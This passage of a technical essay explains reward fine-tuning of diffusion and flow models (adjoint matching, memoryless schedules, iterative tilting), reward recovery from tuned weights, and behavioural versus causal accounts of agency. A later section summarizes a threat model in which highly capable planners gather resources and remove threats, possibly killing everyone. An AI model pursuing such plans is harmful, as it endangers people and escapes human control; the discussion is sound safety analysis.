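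The schedule works because it leaves the starting noise with no information about the finished sample. *Are we really tilting?* derives the process that runs the sampler backwards from a finished sample z, and finds that the learned score drops out with this σ. The reversed process only shrinks z toward zero and adds noise. At time t, the result has mean t·z and variance (1−t)², the same as a blend of z with fresh noise. At t=0, where the sampler starts, nothing of z is left.

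Other schedules also achieve independence, and Proposition 1 of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues identifies all of them. Their condition amounts to requiring that the integral of σ(t)²/(2β(t)²) from t=0 to any later time before t=1 is infinite, so the sampler has to add unlimited noise in its first moments. No constant σ qualifies, however large. In the standard flow, σ² = k(1−t)/t qualifies for every positive k, including values below the memoryless schedule's k = 2.

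Theorem 1 shows why k=2 is still special. A developer who fine-tunes with one noise schedule and wants samples from every other schedule to follow the tilted distribution must fine-tune with σ² = 2η.

The reason is bridge preservation, which means that the optimal push doesn't change the distribution of the base model's paths to a given finished sample. Under the memoryless schedule, those paths look like the finished sample blended with fresh noise. The tuned model's unfinished samples therefore have the same distribution as tilted samples with noise added in the usual way. So the tuned network has learned the score of an ordinary diffusion model for the tilted distribution, and the usual conversion between noise levels applies.

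In the Gaussian example, fine-tuning with σ² = k(1−t)/t and then sampling with that same noise gives the correct mean c for every k. Converting the tuned network to noiseless sampling gives a mean of 4c/(k+2), which is correct only for k = 2. The mean is 1.33c for k = 1 and 0.67c for k = 4.

Being able to switch samplers is useful because the memoryless schedule needs very small steps near t=0. With steps of 0.02 and a standard normal base model, the step from t=0.02 to t=0.04 removes all but about 4% of the starting value, but adds noise with a variance of 1.96, when the variance at t=0.04 should be 0.92. Later steps shrink the excess, though some error remains.

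Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the memoryless schedule on an image generator using ClipScore, which rates how well an image matches its prompt. The base model scored lower with the memoryless schedule (24.2) than without sampling noise (28.3). After they fine-tuned it with the memoryless schedule, it scored 30.6 with that schedule and 31.7 without noise, so the improvement carried over to a sampler not used in training. In a one-dimensional test, where they could inspect the whole distribution, fine-tuning with a constant σ gave biased results, while the memoryless schedule reached the tilted distribution.

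Both theorems assume a perfectly trained base model and describe the optimum of the control problem rather than what a finite training run achieves. The implementation also offsets σ slightly to avoid dividing by zero at t=0, but this need not do much harm. In the Gaussian example, starting at t=0.02 leaves a correlation of about 0.02, which lowers the mean by less than 0.1%.

It is also possible to learn the tilted score without solving a control problem at all. Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, divide the tilt into N small ones and update the score after each. For the standard flow, the update is

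s_new(x,t) = s_old(x,t) + (λ/N) · t/(1−t)² · Cov(z, r(z) | x)

The covariance is over the finished samples z that could have produced the noisy point x. If samples further in some direction tend to have higher rewards, the score shifts in that direction. The correction is zero at t=0, so the starting distribution does not change.

The method blends each finished sample with fresh noise rather than the noise that produced it, so initial-value bias does not arise. It needs only the reward's value at each sample, not its gradient. However, each update has an error of order 1/N², and Pachebat and colleagues tested the method only on a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions with a linear reward.

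### Fine-tuning without sampling noise

A May 2026 paper gives up the exact tilt in order to avoid the large early noise. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, adapt Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' training algorithm to a deterministic sampler. They add the push directly to the velocity, without multiplying it by σ:

dx/dt = v(x,t) + u(x,t)

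The push therefore still works when the sampler adds no noise. Guo and colleagues say the result is not exactly the tilted distribution, and they accept this in return for much faster convergence.

Their penalty is a function of the push's size, such as its square or fourth power. As in the noiseless guidance of Huang and colleagues, even the squared penalty is not a KL divergence here, and the error can be in the opposite direction to initial-value bias. In the Gaussian example with the reward c·x, penalizing ½|u|² gives a mean of 1.57c instead of the tilted distribution's c, whereas the naive stochastic problem always gives a mean below c. With a fourth-power penalty, the shift in the mean is proportional to the cube root of c, so doubling c increases the shift by only 26%, when it should double.

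Guo and colleagues also apply the push only during the last part of sampling. On FLUX.2-Klein, an image generator with 4 billion parameters, this cuts the time for one training update from 345 seconds to 32. They support the shortcut with experiments and a simple model. In the model, the starting noise has variance s², the finished samples have variance 1, and the best push is strongest at t = s²/(1+s²). Ordinary starting noise has s² = 1, so the peak is at t = 0.5. This gives little reason to restrict the push to the last few steps, so the case for doing so rests mainly on the experiments.

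On FLUX.2-Klein and a smaller generator, the method raised several scores that predict human preferences and preserved diversity better than the methods Guo and colleagues compared it with. They consider the tilted distribution a restrictive goal for fine-tuning, and a developer who mainly wants better images may agree. But even if training converges perfectly, a model tuned this way generally has a different output distribution from one guided exactly at run time.

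## How adjoint matching stores the reward in the weights

With the memoryless schedule, the best push, σ·∇log h, produces exactly the tilted distribution, but a developer still has to find that push. Adjoint matching, a training algorithm by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, learns it from the reward's gradient at finished samples.

### One round of training

The tuned model starts as a copy of the base model. For the standard flow, each round of training has four steps.

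1. The training program generates a batch of samples from the current tuned model with the memoryless schedule, and records every intermediate point:

   x_{t+δ} = x_t + δ·(2·v_tuned(x_t,t) − x_t/t) + √δ·σ(t)·ε

2. At each finished sample, it computes the reward's gradient and sets a(1) = −λ·∇r(x_1).

3. It carries this vector backwards along the recorded path:

   a(t−δ) = a(t) + δ·J(x_t,t)ᵀ·a(t)

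   Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the base model's drift, 2·v_base − x/t, with respect to x.

4. It adjusts the tuned model's weights to reduce the sum, over the steps of the path, of

   | (2/σ)·(v_tuned − v_base) + σ·a |²

The vector a(t) is the lean adjoint. It measures, with the sign reversed, how much a small shift of the unfinished sample x_t would change the final reward if the base model's drift carried that shift to the end. The paper's pseudocode for diffusion models leaves out the minus sign in step 2, so following it literally would train the model toward low rewards.

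Many paths pass near the same point, and each brings back a different a(t). A network that minimizes squared error predicts their average, so training settles where

v_tuned(x,t) − v_base(x,t) = −(σ²/2) · E[a(t) | x_t = x]

In the Gaussian example, with a standard normal base model, reward c·x and λ=1, the reward's gradient is c everywhere. Carrying it backwards gives −a(t) = c·t/(t²+(1−t)²), which is exactly ∇log h. Its value is c at t=0.5 and 0.12c at t=0.1. The tuned velocity therefore exceeds the base velocity by c·(1−t)/(t²+(1−t)²), and a noiseless sampler with this velocity produces samples with mean c, the mean of the tilted distribution. Every path gives the same a(t) here, so a single perfect regression would be enough. With a more complex reward or base model, a(t) varies from path to path, and the paths change as the model improves, so training takes many rounds.

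### Why the shortened equation still finds the optimum

Control theory has a standard vector for this purpose, the full adjoint A(t), which is the gradient of the whole remaining cost. That cost includes the penalty for future pushes, and a shift in x_t also changes what those pushes will be. The full adjoint therefore follows a longer equation:

dA/dt = −(∇b)ᵀA − (∇u)ᵀ(u + σA)

The lean adjoint keeps only the first term on the right. At the optimum, the push u at any point equals the average of −σA over the paths through that point, so u + σA averages to zero there. The factor ∇u depends only on the point, so the second term averages to zero too. This is because a small change to the optimal push doesn't change the expected cost to first order, as in ordinary optimization.

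On any single path the second term is usually not zero, so it adds noise to the training signal. Removing it also avoids computing ∇u. The full and lean adjoints can differ greatly in size. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues ignore squared errors above a cutoff during training, and they set that cutoff a thousand times higher for the full adjoint than for the lean one.

Before training converges, the second term does not average to zero, so the lean adjoint is not the gradient of the current model's expected cost. Training could in principle settle on the wrong push. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues rule this out by looking at any push û where the average training signal is zero:

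- At such a push, û equals the average of −σ·a, because that is what the regression fits.
- The missing term, computed with a in place of A, then averages to zero, so adding it back changes nothing.
- The average of a therefore satisfies the full adjoint's averaged equation. That equation has only one solution, so the two averages are equal.
- So û equals −σ times the gradient of its own expected future cost. The cost then satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose unique solution is the value function V, and û is the optimal push.

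The definition of h gives a more direct check. With the base sampler's random draws held fixed, differentiating h, the average of exp(λ·r(x_1)), with respect to x_t gives the average of exp(λ·r(x_1))·(−a(t)). Dividing by h turns the exponential into the weights that convert an average over base paths into an average over the optimal sampler's paths. The gradient of log h is therefore the average of −a(t) over the optimal sampler's paths, which are the paths the model trains on once it has converged.

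The proof assumes the function u can take any value at every point. A real network has a limited number of weights, so its training can still stop at a different u from the one the proof identifies.

### Backpropagation and weighted regression

A more obvious approach is to treat the whole sampler as one long calculation and differentiate the objective through it. This backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every step, which take a lot of memory unless the program recomputes them. The optimization problem is also highly non-convex, and several groups have reported unstable training. In adjoint matching, the recorded points and the adjoint are fixed by the time the weights change, so the program can compute the regression at all steps in parallel. Even so, a training update took 156 seconds, compared with 152 for backpropagation and 204 for the full adjoint.

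Another approach regresses onto an estimate of the optimal push. The estimate is only valid for paths from the optimal sampler, so each path from the current model needs a weight to correct for the difference. The weighted regression is convex, but the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of values in a sample. Suppose the base model produces 16,384 independent standard normal values and the reward is 0.1 times their sum. The useful fraction of a weighted batch is then about e^−164, so in practice one path would have nearly all the weight. Adjoint matching needs no weights because its regression target is valid for paths from the current model.

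### The 2024 image experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image flow model that they had trained themselves. The reward was ImageReward, a network that predicts which images people prefer, and they used 40 sampling steps and 40,000 prompts for each training run. They then scored the results with ClipScore and two other networks: HPSv2 for human preference, and DreamSim for how much images from the same prompt differ. These are the averages over three runs, with noiseless sampling:

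| Model | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| Backpropagation with KL penalty | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Full adjoint | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint matching, λ=1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint matching, λ=12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

DRaFT backpropagates the reward through the last step (DRaFT-1) or all 40 steps (DRaFT-40), and ReFL scores an estimate of the finished image made partway through sampling. Neither has a KL penalty, so developers limit the drift from the base model by stopping early. Adjoint matching's clearest advantage is diversity. Its HPSv2 score at λ=12,500 is statistically indistinguishable from DRaFT-1's, but its images differ from one another much more. The backpropagation and full-adjoint rows use the same penalty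 and λ=12,500 as the last row, so the gap between them and the last row comes from the training algorithm and how far training progressed in roughly the same time.

These scores do not measure the distance to the tilted distribution. At λ=12,500, raising an image's ImageReward score by 0.01 multiplies its weight by e^125. Increasing λ from 2,500 to 12,500 should therefore change the target greatly, yet ClipScore rose by only 0.01 and diversity fell from 39.9 to 37.2. Either the model had little more reward to gain, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

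The implementation also departs from the theorem. The adjoint tends to grow as it travels backwards, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues capped the loss at each step, and a capped term has no effect on the weights. Early in sampling, only about a quarter of the terms stayed below the cap. They always trained on every step in the last quarter of sampling, which they considered critical for image quality.

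Guo and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to treat a high reward as evidence of an accurate tilt. They trained an ImageNet generator to maximize HPSv2, on a scale where the base model scored 0.183. Stochastic adjoint matching over all 50 steps reached 0.279, below DRaFT-1 at 0.296, but training only the last ten steps reached 0.319. The shortened problem has a different optimum because it cannot change the distribution of the unfinished samples it starts from, which is initial-value bias with a later start. In the Gaussian example, the optimal push that acts only after t=0.8 produces a mean of 0.06c instead of the c that the tilt requires.

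On the larger FLUX.2-Klein generator, DRaFT-1 scored 0.458 and Guo and colleagues' deterministic adjoint matching over the full path scored 0.382. However, adjoint matching kept more of the base model's variety, scoring 0.262 on that measure compared with 0.080 for DRaFT-1.

### Reward values without gradients

Adjoint matching needs the gradient of the reward, which a physics simulation or a human rating may not provide. Iterative tilting, from December 2025, does not need the gradient because it builds up the tilted score in N small updates. In each update, a copy of the model learns the corrected score and then generates the samples for the next update.

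If every update is accurate, the final network contains the same score that adjoint matching aims for. Pachebat and colleagues report that the method recovers the target in their two-dimensional test, but their results don't clearly support this. The average negative log-likelihood was between 6.3 and 7.2 for N from 20 to 200 and did not improve steadily with N. Exact samples from the target would give about 2.8, and samples from the untuned base model about 6.8. So either the training hardly changed the model, or the evaluation compared it with the wrong distribution.

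### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

A September 2026 method changes the target itself. Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, fine-tune a flow map, which is a network that jumps from any time in the sampling process to any later time in one evaluation. They call the result a Wasserstein-tilted flow map, after a measure of the cost of moving one distribution onto another. The sampler has no noise, and training maximizes the average of

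λ·r(x_1) − ½ ∫₀¹ |u(x_t,t)|² dt

where the sampler adds u directly to the velocity. As in the deterministic method of Guo and colleagues, this penalty is not a KL divergence. Mammadov and colleagues prove that each starting noise simply goes to the endpoint with the best balance of reward and steering cost. Under the tilted distribution, two samples with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, but this method can move samples from one to the other. It can also move many samples into regions that the base model rarely reaches. That helps if the reward is right about those regions, but a learned reward is often least reliable there.

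The jumps greatly reduce the computation needed for training. To estimate the value of an unfinished sample, the program jumps to one random later time, measures the push there to estimate the whole remaining penalty, and jumps to the end. In a text-to-image test with HPSv2 as the reward, the base model scored 0.274 with 50 steps, adjoint matching 0.357 and the new method 0.398. The two tuned models had similar diversity. With only four steps, the new method scored 0.401. The new method matched adjoint matching's best score with 47 times less computation, not counting the computation needed to make the original flow map.

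In these image experiments, Mammadov and colleagues applied the reward's gradient at the finished image directly to the unfinished one, without backpropagating it through the flow map. Their proof of optimality covers the version with backpropagation.

Changing the penalty does not by itself distinguish fine-tuning from guidance, because Huang and colleagues use the same kind of objective to guide a noiseless sampler at run time. If exact versions of the two methods used the same base model, reward, λ and penalty, they would again share an optimum, but it would not be the tilted distribution.

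### What the tuned weights contain

If adjoint matching converges fully on the standard flow, the two velocity fields are related by

v_tuned(x,t) = v_base(x,t) + ((1−t)/t) · ∇log h(x,t)

The tuned network stores the sum on the right as a single function. The program evaluates only this network to generate a sample, so a developer could delete the reward model and the base model without changing any output.

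Someone who has both the base model and the tuned one can recover the reward. Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilted distribution gives

r(x) = (1/λ) · log( p_tuned(x) / p_base(x) ) + constant

In the three-plan example, the logarithms of these ratios are −1.12, 0.88 and 3.89. Shifting all three so that plan A is at zero gives 0, 2 and 5, the original rewards. The two models do not determine the constant, (log Z)/λ, so only differences in reward can be recovered. If λ is also unknown, the scale of those differences is unknown too.

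For an image model, one can compute log p(x) by running the noiseless sampler backwards from x and adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the path. Alternatively, dividing the difference between the velocity fields by (1−t)/t gives ∇log h, which approaches λ·∇r near t=1. But at t=0.975 the division multiplies any error in the velocities by 39. Both methods work only for samples that the base model can produce.

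The formula also gives a reward for models that nobody trained on one. If a developer fine-tunes a model on more pictures of dogs, the log-ratio is higher for the kinds of pictures that became more common, and the tuned model is exactly optimal for that "reward". Recovering a reward from two models therefore doesn't show that training used one.

With the tuned model alone, even this much is impossible. For any other prior q that can produce the same samples,

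p(x)·exp(λ·r(x)) = q(x)·exp( λ·r(x) + log(p(x)/q(x)) )

The right-hand side is also a prior multiplied by the exponential of a reward, and it describes exactly the same model. Here are three ways to split the tuned model in the three-plan example, with λ=1 and the reward of plan A set to zero:

| Assumed prior for A, B and C | Implied reward for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 (the real base model) | 0, 2, 5 |
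| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, −0.30, 0.50 |
| 0.295, 0.218, 0.487 (the tuned model itself) | 0, 0, 0 |

If we assume equal prior probabilities, plan B seems worse than plan A, although its real reward is higher. In the Gaussian example, the inferred reward can even reverse direction, because a tuned model with mean c could come from a base model with mean 0 and a reward of c·x, or from a base model with mean 2c and a reward of −c·x.

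The network's behaviour at intermediate times does not settle the question either. With the memoryless schedule, the fully tuned velocity field is the ordinary one for the tilted distribution. A developer who trained a flow model from scratch on samples from that distribution, without any reward, would obtain the same velocity field. The weights of the two networks could still differ, so a particular training run could leave traces of the reward in the network's internal structure, but the function it computes would not reveal them.

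## The view that the same distribution means the same agency

We can't tell from the function a tuned network computes whether a reward shaped it, so one response is to judge systems only by what they do. On this view, a guided planner and a fine-tuned one that behave alike are equally agents, whether the computation took place during training or at run time.

### Planning as a form of prediction

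Control as inference turns the choice of actions into a question about probabilities. Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step, which stands for whether that step was optimal. Its probability depends on the reward:

P(yes | state, action) = exp(reward)

This requires rewards of zero or less, but subtracting a constant from every reward achieves that without changing the result. Now suppose that every step came out "yes", and ask which trajectory the robot followed. Bayes' rule gives

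P(trajectory | every step "yes") ∝ P(trajectory) · exp(total reward)

which is the tilted distribution with λ=1.

For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to take a short route with a total reward of −1 or a long one with a total of −3. The probability that every step comes out "yes" is 0.37 on the short route and 0.05 on the long one. If every step does come out "yes", the probability that the robot took the short route is 0.88. A planner that weights each route by the exponential of its total reward also chooses the short route with probability 0.88. The two calculations are the same, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which is prediction and which is planning.

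Levine finds the best action at each step by working backwards from the end and computing the probability that all the remaining steps will be "yes". This is the h-function again, with the robot's time steps in place of denoising steps. If each action has only one possible outcome, the logarithm of this probability follows the Bellman equation, the standard rule of planning, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to.

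In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues sort existing algorithms by how they approximate this conditional distribution. Iterative methods, which include most planning programs, compute the approximation afresh for each state. Amortized methods learn a function from states to answers. They include most learned policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The chart's category for amortized methods that output whole plans was empty, and a fine-tuned trajectory diffusion model would now belong there.

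Millidge and colleagues say that the two approaches have "subtly different objectives", because training averages the objective over a dataset of states. If a network is flexible enough to fit each state separately, it has the same optimum in each state as an iterative method. A smaller network has to trade some states off against others.

### Reading goals from behaviour

Planning and prediction may share their arithmetic, but systems can do that arithmetic in different ways. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives a reason to think that these differences don't affect agency. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues summarize it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. If two systems behave the same way, attributing a goal helps us predict both equally well, so any goal we may attribute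 to one we may also attribute to the other.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation in 2018. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the calculation uses Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of a system's observed behaviour. Either the system is an agent that usually picks the best action for some goal, with simpler goals more probable in advance, or it is just a device. The evidence is the behaviour alone, so the method gives the same result for a guided planner and a fine-tuned one that behave alike. Xu and Rivera point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

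MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of their own, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It scores a policy by how well the hypothesis that it pursues a certain goal predicts its actions, compared with random guessing. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

max over β of E[ log π_β(action) − log(1/n) ]

where π_β(action) is proportional to exp(β × the action's average utility), and the average E is over the actions the system really takes. Utility measures how well an outcome meets the goal. In their example, a mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

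The definition uses only the policy, the environment and the goal, so two systems with identical policies in the same environment must get the same score, even if their weights differ or only one of them searches. However, the score averages only over situations that arise under the policy, so it doesn't measure what either system would do elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that examining a network's internal algorithms might give more robust answers, but they consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

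Xu and Rivera also define their own measure in terms of behaviour, as how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing a policy at random. But when they applied the idea to a language model, they trained a classifier on the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes. The classifier distinguished between models they had fine-tuned on the loss from one token per text and models they had fine-tuned on the loss from every token. Such a classifier could give different scores to two models with identical outputs, so it does not follow the principle that only behaviour counts.

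Bengio and colleagues think that even the instant chess network plans implicitly, and they suggest ways of reducing the risk that don't rely on removing a run-time search. These include narrowing a system's knowledge, limiting the actions it can take, and keeping its planning horizon short. In Diffuser, the planning horizon is the number of columns in the table of states and actions, and fine-tuning on a reward doesn't change that number.

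Their description of an agentic AI as one that is "trained to pursue a goal" fits the behavioural view less well than the rest of their account. It suits the fine-tuned planner better than the guided one, whose trajectory model was trained without a reward. Taken literally, it would make the fine-tuned planner, which does no search, the more agentic of the two.

### Danger in the plan itself

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rob Bensinger argues that it may not be necessary to decide what an agent is for safety purposes. He says the danger of advanced AI comes from any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is very hard to reach, rather than from "something murky" about agents.

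In the post, Bensinger asks us to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that someone could write down, with the odds weighted by length. We know only that the plan would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious task, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. A task that hard usually requires capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, and plans are more likely to succeed if they also gather resources and remove potential threats. A plan can include those steps even if nobody wanted them.

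If this view is right, replacing guidance with exact fine-tuning does not reduce the danger. The chance of drawing a harmful plan is the sum of p*(x) over all harmful plans x, and both systems have the same p*. If plan C in the three-plan example were the harmful one, each system would produce it in 49% of runs. This part of the case is the most useful to a safety engineer because it doesn't depend on a theory of agency. For the same reason, it can't establish that the two systems have equal agency, only that they are equally dangerous.

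A diffusion planner starts from a distribution of plans that its base model learned from examples, and harmful plans may be extremely rare in that distribution. How much protection this gives depends on the reward. Suppose harmful plans have a base probability of one in a billion, and their reward is R higher than that of all other plans. They make up 0.002% of the tilted distribution when λ·R = 10, but 99.99% when λ·R = 30. They reach half of it when λ·R is about 21, the natural logarithm of a billion.

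Bensinger expects even systems that learn by imitating humans to resemble random plans more than human ones once they can do such hard tasks. Bensinger argues for this by analogy, without measurements: a system can model humans without being like one, just as it can model clouds. The guided and fine-tuned planners start from the same base model, so they are equally dangerous whether or not Bensinger is right.

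### One behaviour, many objectives

One objection to judging agency by behaviour is that behaviour doesn't reveal a unique objective. The same tuned model fits many combinations of prior and reward. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a similar problem with beliefs, where the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Levine's example is a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels the highway. A drone with a correct map and the goal of blocking traffic could fly the same route.

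Anyone who defines a behavioural measure has to assume an answer to such questions. MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares every policy with uniformly random choice, which gives odd results in the three-plan example. With the reward as the goal, the guided and fine-tuned systems both score 0.03 out of a possible 1.10. The base model scores 0.74, although it was neither tuned nor guided toward the reward, because it almost always picks the plan with zero reward and the measure also counts reliably avoiding a reward as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give the base model −0.74. The tilt then raises the score by 0.77, but only someone who knows the base model's score can see this.

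A defender of the behavioural view can reply that this ambiguity affects both systems equally. A critic may object that we know the guided system's real objective because its reward is a separate function. But an engineer could build a second guided system from the split with equal base probabilities and rewards of 0, −0.30 and 0.50, and it would behave just like the original. Even an explicit reward function is therefore only one of many possible descriptions of what the system pursues.

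The two guided systems do behave differently if someone changes one of their parts. Doubling λ raises the probability of plan C to 97% in the original system but only to 64% in the second. Causal definitions of agency use such changes, but a measure based on current behaviour can't detect them. The objection therefore limits what we can learn about a system's goal by watching it, but it doesn't show that guided and fine-tuned systems differ in agency.

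### When the tilt also changes the luck

A more serious problem arises when a trajectory includes events that the robot doesn't control. Suppose a safe act earns a reward of 1, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns nothing. Both have an average reward of 1. The prior gives each act a probability of 0.5, and λ=1.

If the odds of the gamble are fixed, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each act by the exponential of its average reward. The averages are equal, so the choice stays at 50/50, whereas reweighting whole trajectories gives a very different split.

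| Trajectory | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.12% |
| Gamble and win | 0.05 | 10 | 1,101.32 | 99.84% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.04% |

The robot now gambles about 99.9% of the time. In the sampled plans, the gamble also nearly always succeeds, although it will still fail nine times out of ten when the robot tries it.

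The proof that the tilted distribution is optimal assumes that the developer can choose any distribution over samples. This is harmless for images, because the sampler produces every pixel, but a trajectory also contains the world's responses. In the example, the tilt raises the chance of winning the gamble from 10% to 99.96%, which raises the average payoff from 1 to almost 10, with a KL penalty of only 2.30. Sergey Levine describes the mistake as assuming that the agent can control the world's dynamics as well as its own actions.

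Levine's fix is to hold the world's odds fixed and let only the policy change. In the example, this replaces one way of valuing the gamble with another:

- Reweighted trajectories: log E[exp(λ·r)] = 7.70
- Fixed odds: λ·E[r] = 1

The average reward is the correct quantity when the randomness comes from the environment, but it is only an approximation in guidance, because the sampler can counteract its own noise.

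Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, conclude that planning is a distinct type of inference that weights the terms measuring randomness in its own way. They find that the types of inference earlier researchers used for planning are adequate only where chance plays a small role. The claim that planning is just conditioned prediction therefore holds exactly in a deterministic world but can fail badly in others.

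How badly depends on λ. The table shows how often the robot gambles in the original example and when the chance of winning is only 1%, which makes the gamble's average reward 0.1.

| λ | 10% chance, reweighted | 10% chance, fixed odds | 1% chance, reweighted | 1% chance, fixed odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 60% | 39% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% | 98.8% | 29% |

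With the 1% gamble, tilting toward the reward lowers the reward the robot earns. An untuned robot that picks each act half the time earns 0.55 on average. At λ=1, the tilted one earns 0.11, although its sampled plans have an average reward of 9.8.

### Optimism in trained planners

Researchers found this problem in sequence models before they found it in diffusion planners. A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward that followed. At run time, a user asks for a high reward and the network outputs the actions that usually preceded one. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested such policies on a task with two gambles and one action that always gives a reward of 1. When asked for a reward of 1, a perfect predictor picks a bad gamble a third of the time, because that gamble sometimes gives 1. Its average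 reward is −0.17, and more data would not raise it.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a past trajectory reached it gives no information about the chance events along the way. Their method, ESPER, therefore sorts past trajectories into groups that give no information about those events, and conditions the policy on each group's average reward.

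| Task | Conditioning on reward | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Average rewards are only a partial solution because, as *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) notes, two very different behaviours can have the same average, and the policy then mixes them.

Optimistic planning can also cause accidents. In a simulated driving task from *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a planner that judged each plan by its worst predicted outcome succeeded in every run. When it used the best predicted outcome instead, it succeeded in only 69% of runs and sometimes collided with the car in front.

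*Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (Banerjee and Schneider, 2026) provides the closest test to the systems in question, using guided diffusion to plan for robots that look for hidden targets with noisy sensors. When the model generated the robot's future beliefs and actions together, as Diffuser does with states and actions, the plans were too optimistic and balanced exploration poorly against using what the robot already knew. The paper instead generates only the actions, given the robot's current beliefs, and guides them with the expected reward. In the gambling example, this would restore the 50/50 choice. A fixed list of actions can't react to new observations, so the robot carries out only the first action and then plans again.

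This optimism affects guided and fine-tuned trajectory models equally, because both are meant to sample the same reweighted trajectories. The remedy, using the expected reward as r, also applies to both, because a developer can reach the resulting tilted distribution over action sequences by guidance or by fine-tuning. The problem weakens the argument that sampling good trajectories amounts to acting rationally, but it doesn't weaken the equivalence between the two methods.

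*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) defends conditioning itself by proving that imitating the actions from successful trajectories never lowers the chance of success, even when outcomes depend partly on chance. At worst, it leaves the success rate almost unchanged. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, for example, one round raises the overall success rate from 50% to just 50.005%. Problems arise when "success" differs from what the designer wants. Counting only very high rewards as success, for instance, favours actions with volatile results over actions with good averages.

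Russo also gives a definition of success that avoids this. It rescales the rewards to between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its reward. In the original example, the safe act and the gamble then both succeed 10% of the time, so conditioning on success leaves the choice at 50/50. With the 1% gamble, conditioning gives the safe act 91% of the time.

Exponential tilting defines success differently, making its probability proportional to exp(λ·r). By Russo's theorem, conditioning on this kind of success raises the average of exp(λ·r), but in the 1% gamble the average of r falls. The tilted planner therefore acts like an agent maximizing the average of exp(λ·r) rather than of r, which greatly favours rare, large payoffs.

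The measure of MacDermott and colleagues leads to the same diagnosis. In the original gamble, a system that gambles 99.9% of the time scores 0 if the goal is a high average payoff, because both acts are equally good for that goal. If the goal is to win the 10, it scores 0.68 out of a possible 0.69. The guided and fine-tuned planners get the same scores, so on the behavioural view they are still equally goal-directed, but toward a goal other than the reward the developer wrote.

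## The view that fine-tuning moves the objective into the training process

A guided planner and a fully fine-tuned one behave alike only while the reward stays the same. If an engineer changes the reward, the guided planner follows the new one on its next run, but the fine-tuned planner keeps following the old one until someone retrains it. The second answer to the question about agency starts from this difference. On this view, fine-tuning moves the objective into the training process, so a safety analysis has to include that process.

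*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this view its clearest formal basis. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, which uses only observed behaviour, might classify the rock as an agent.

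### Testing a mouse

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

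| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

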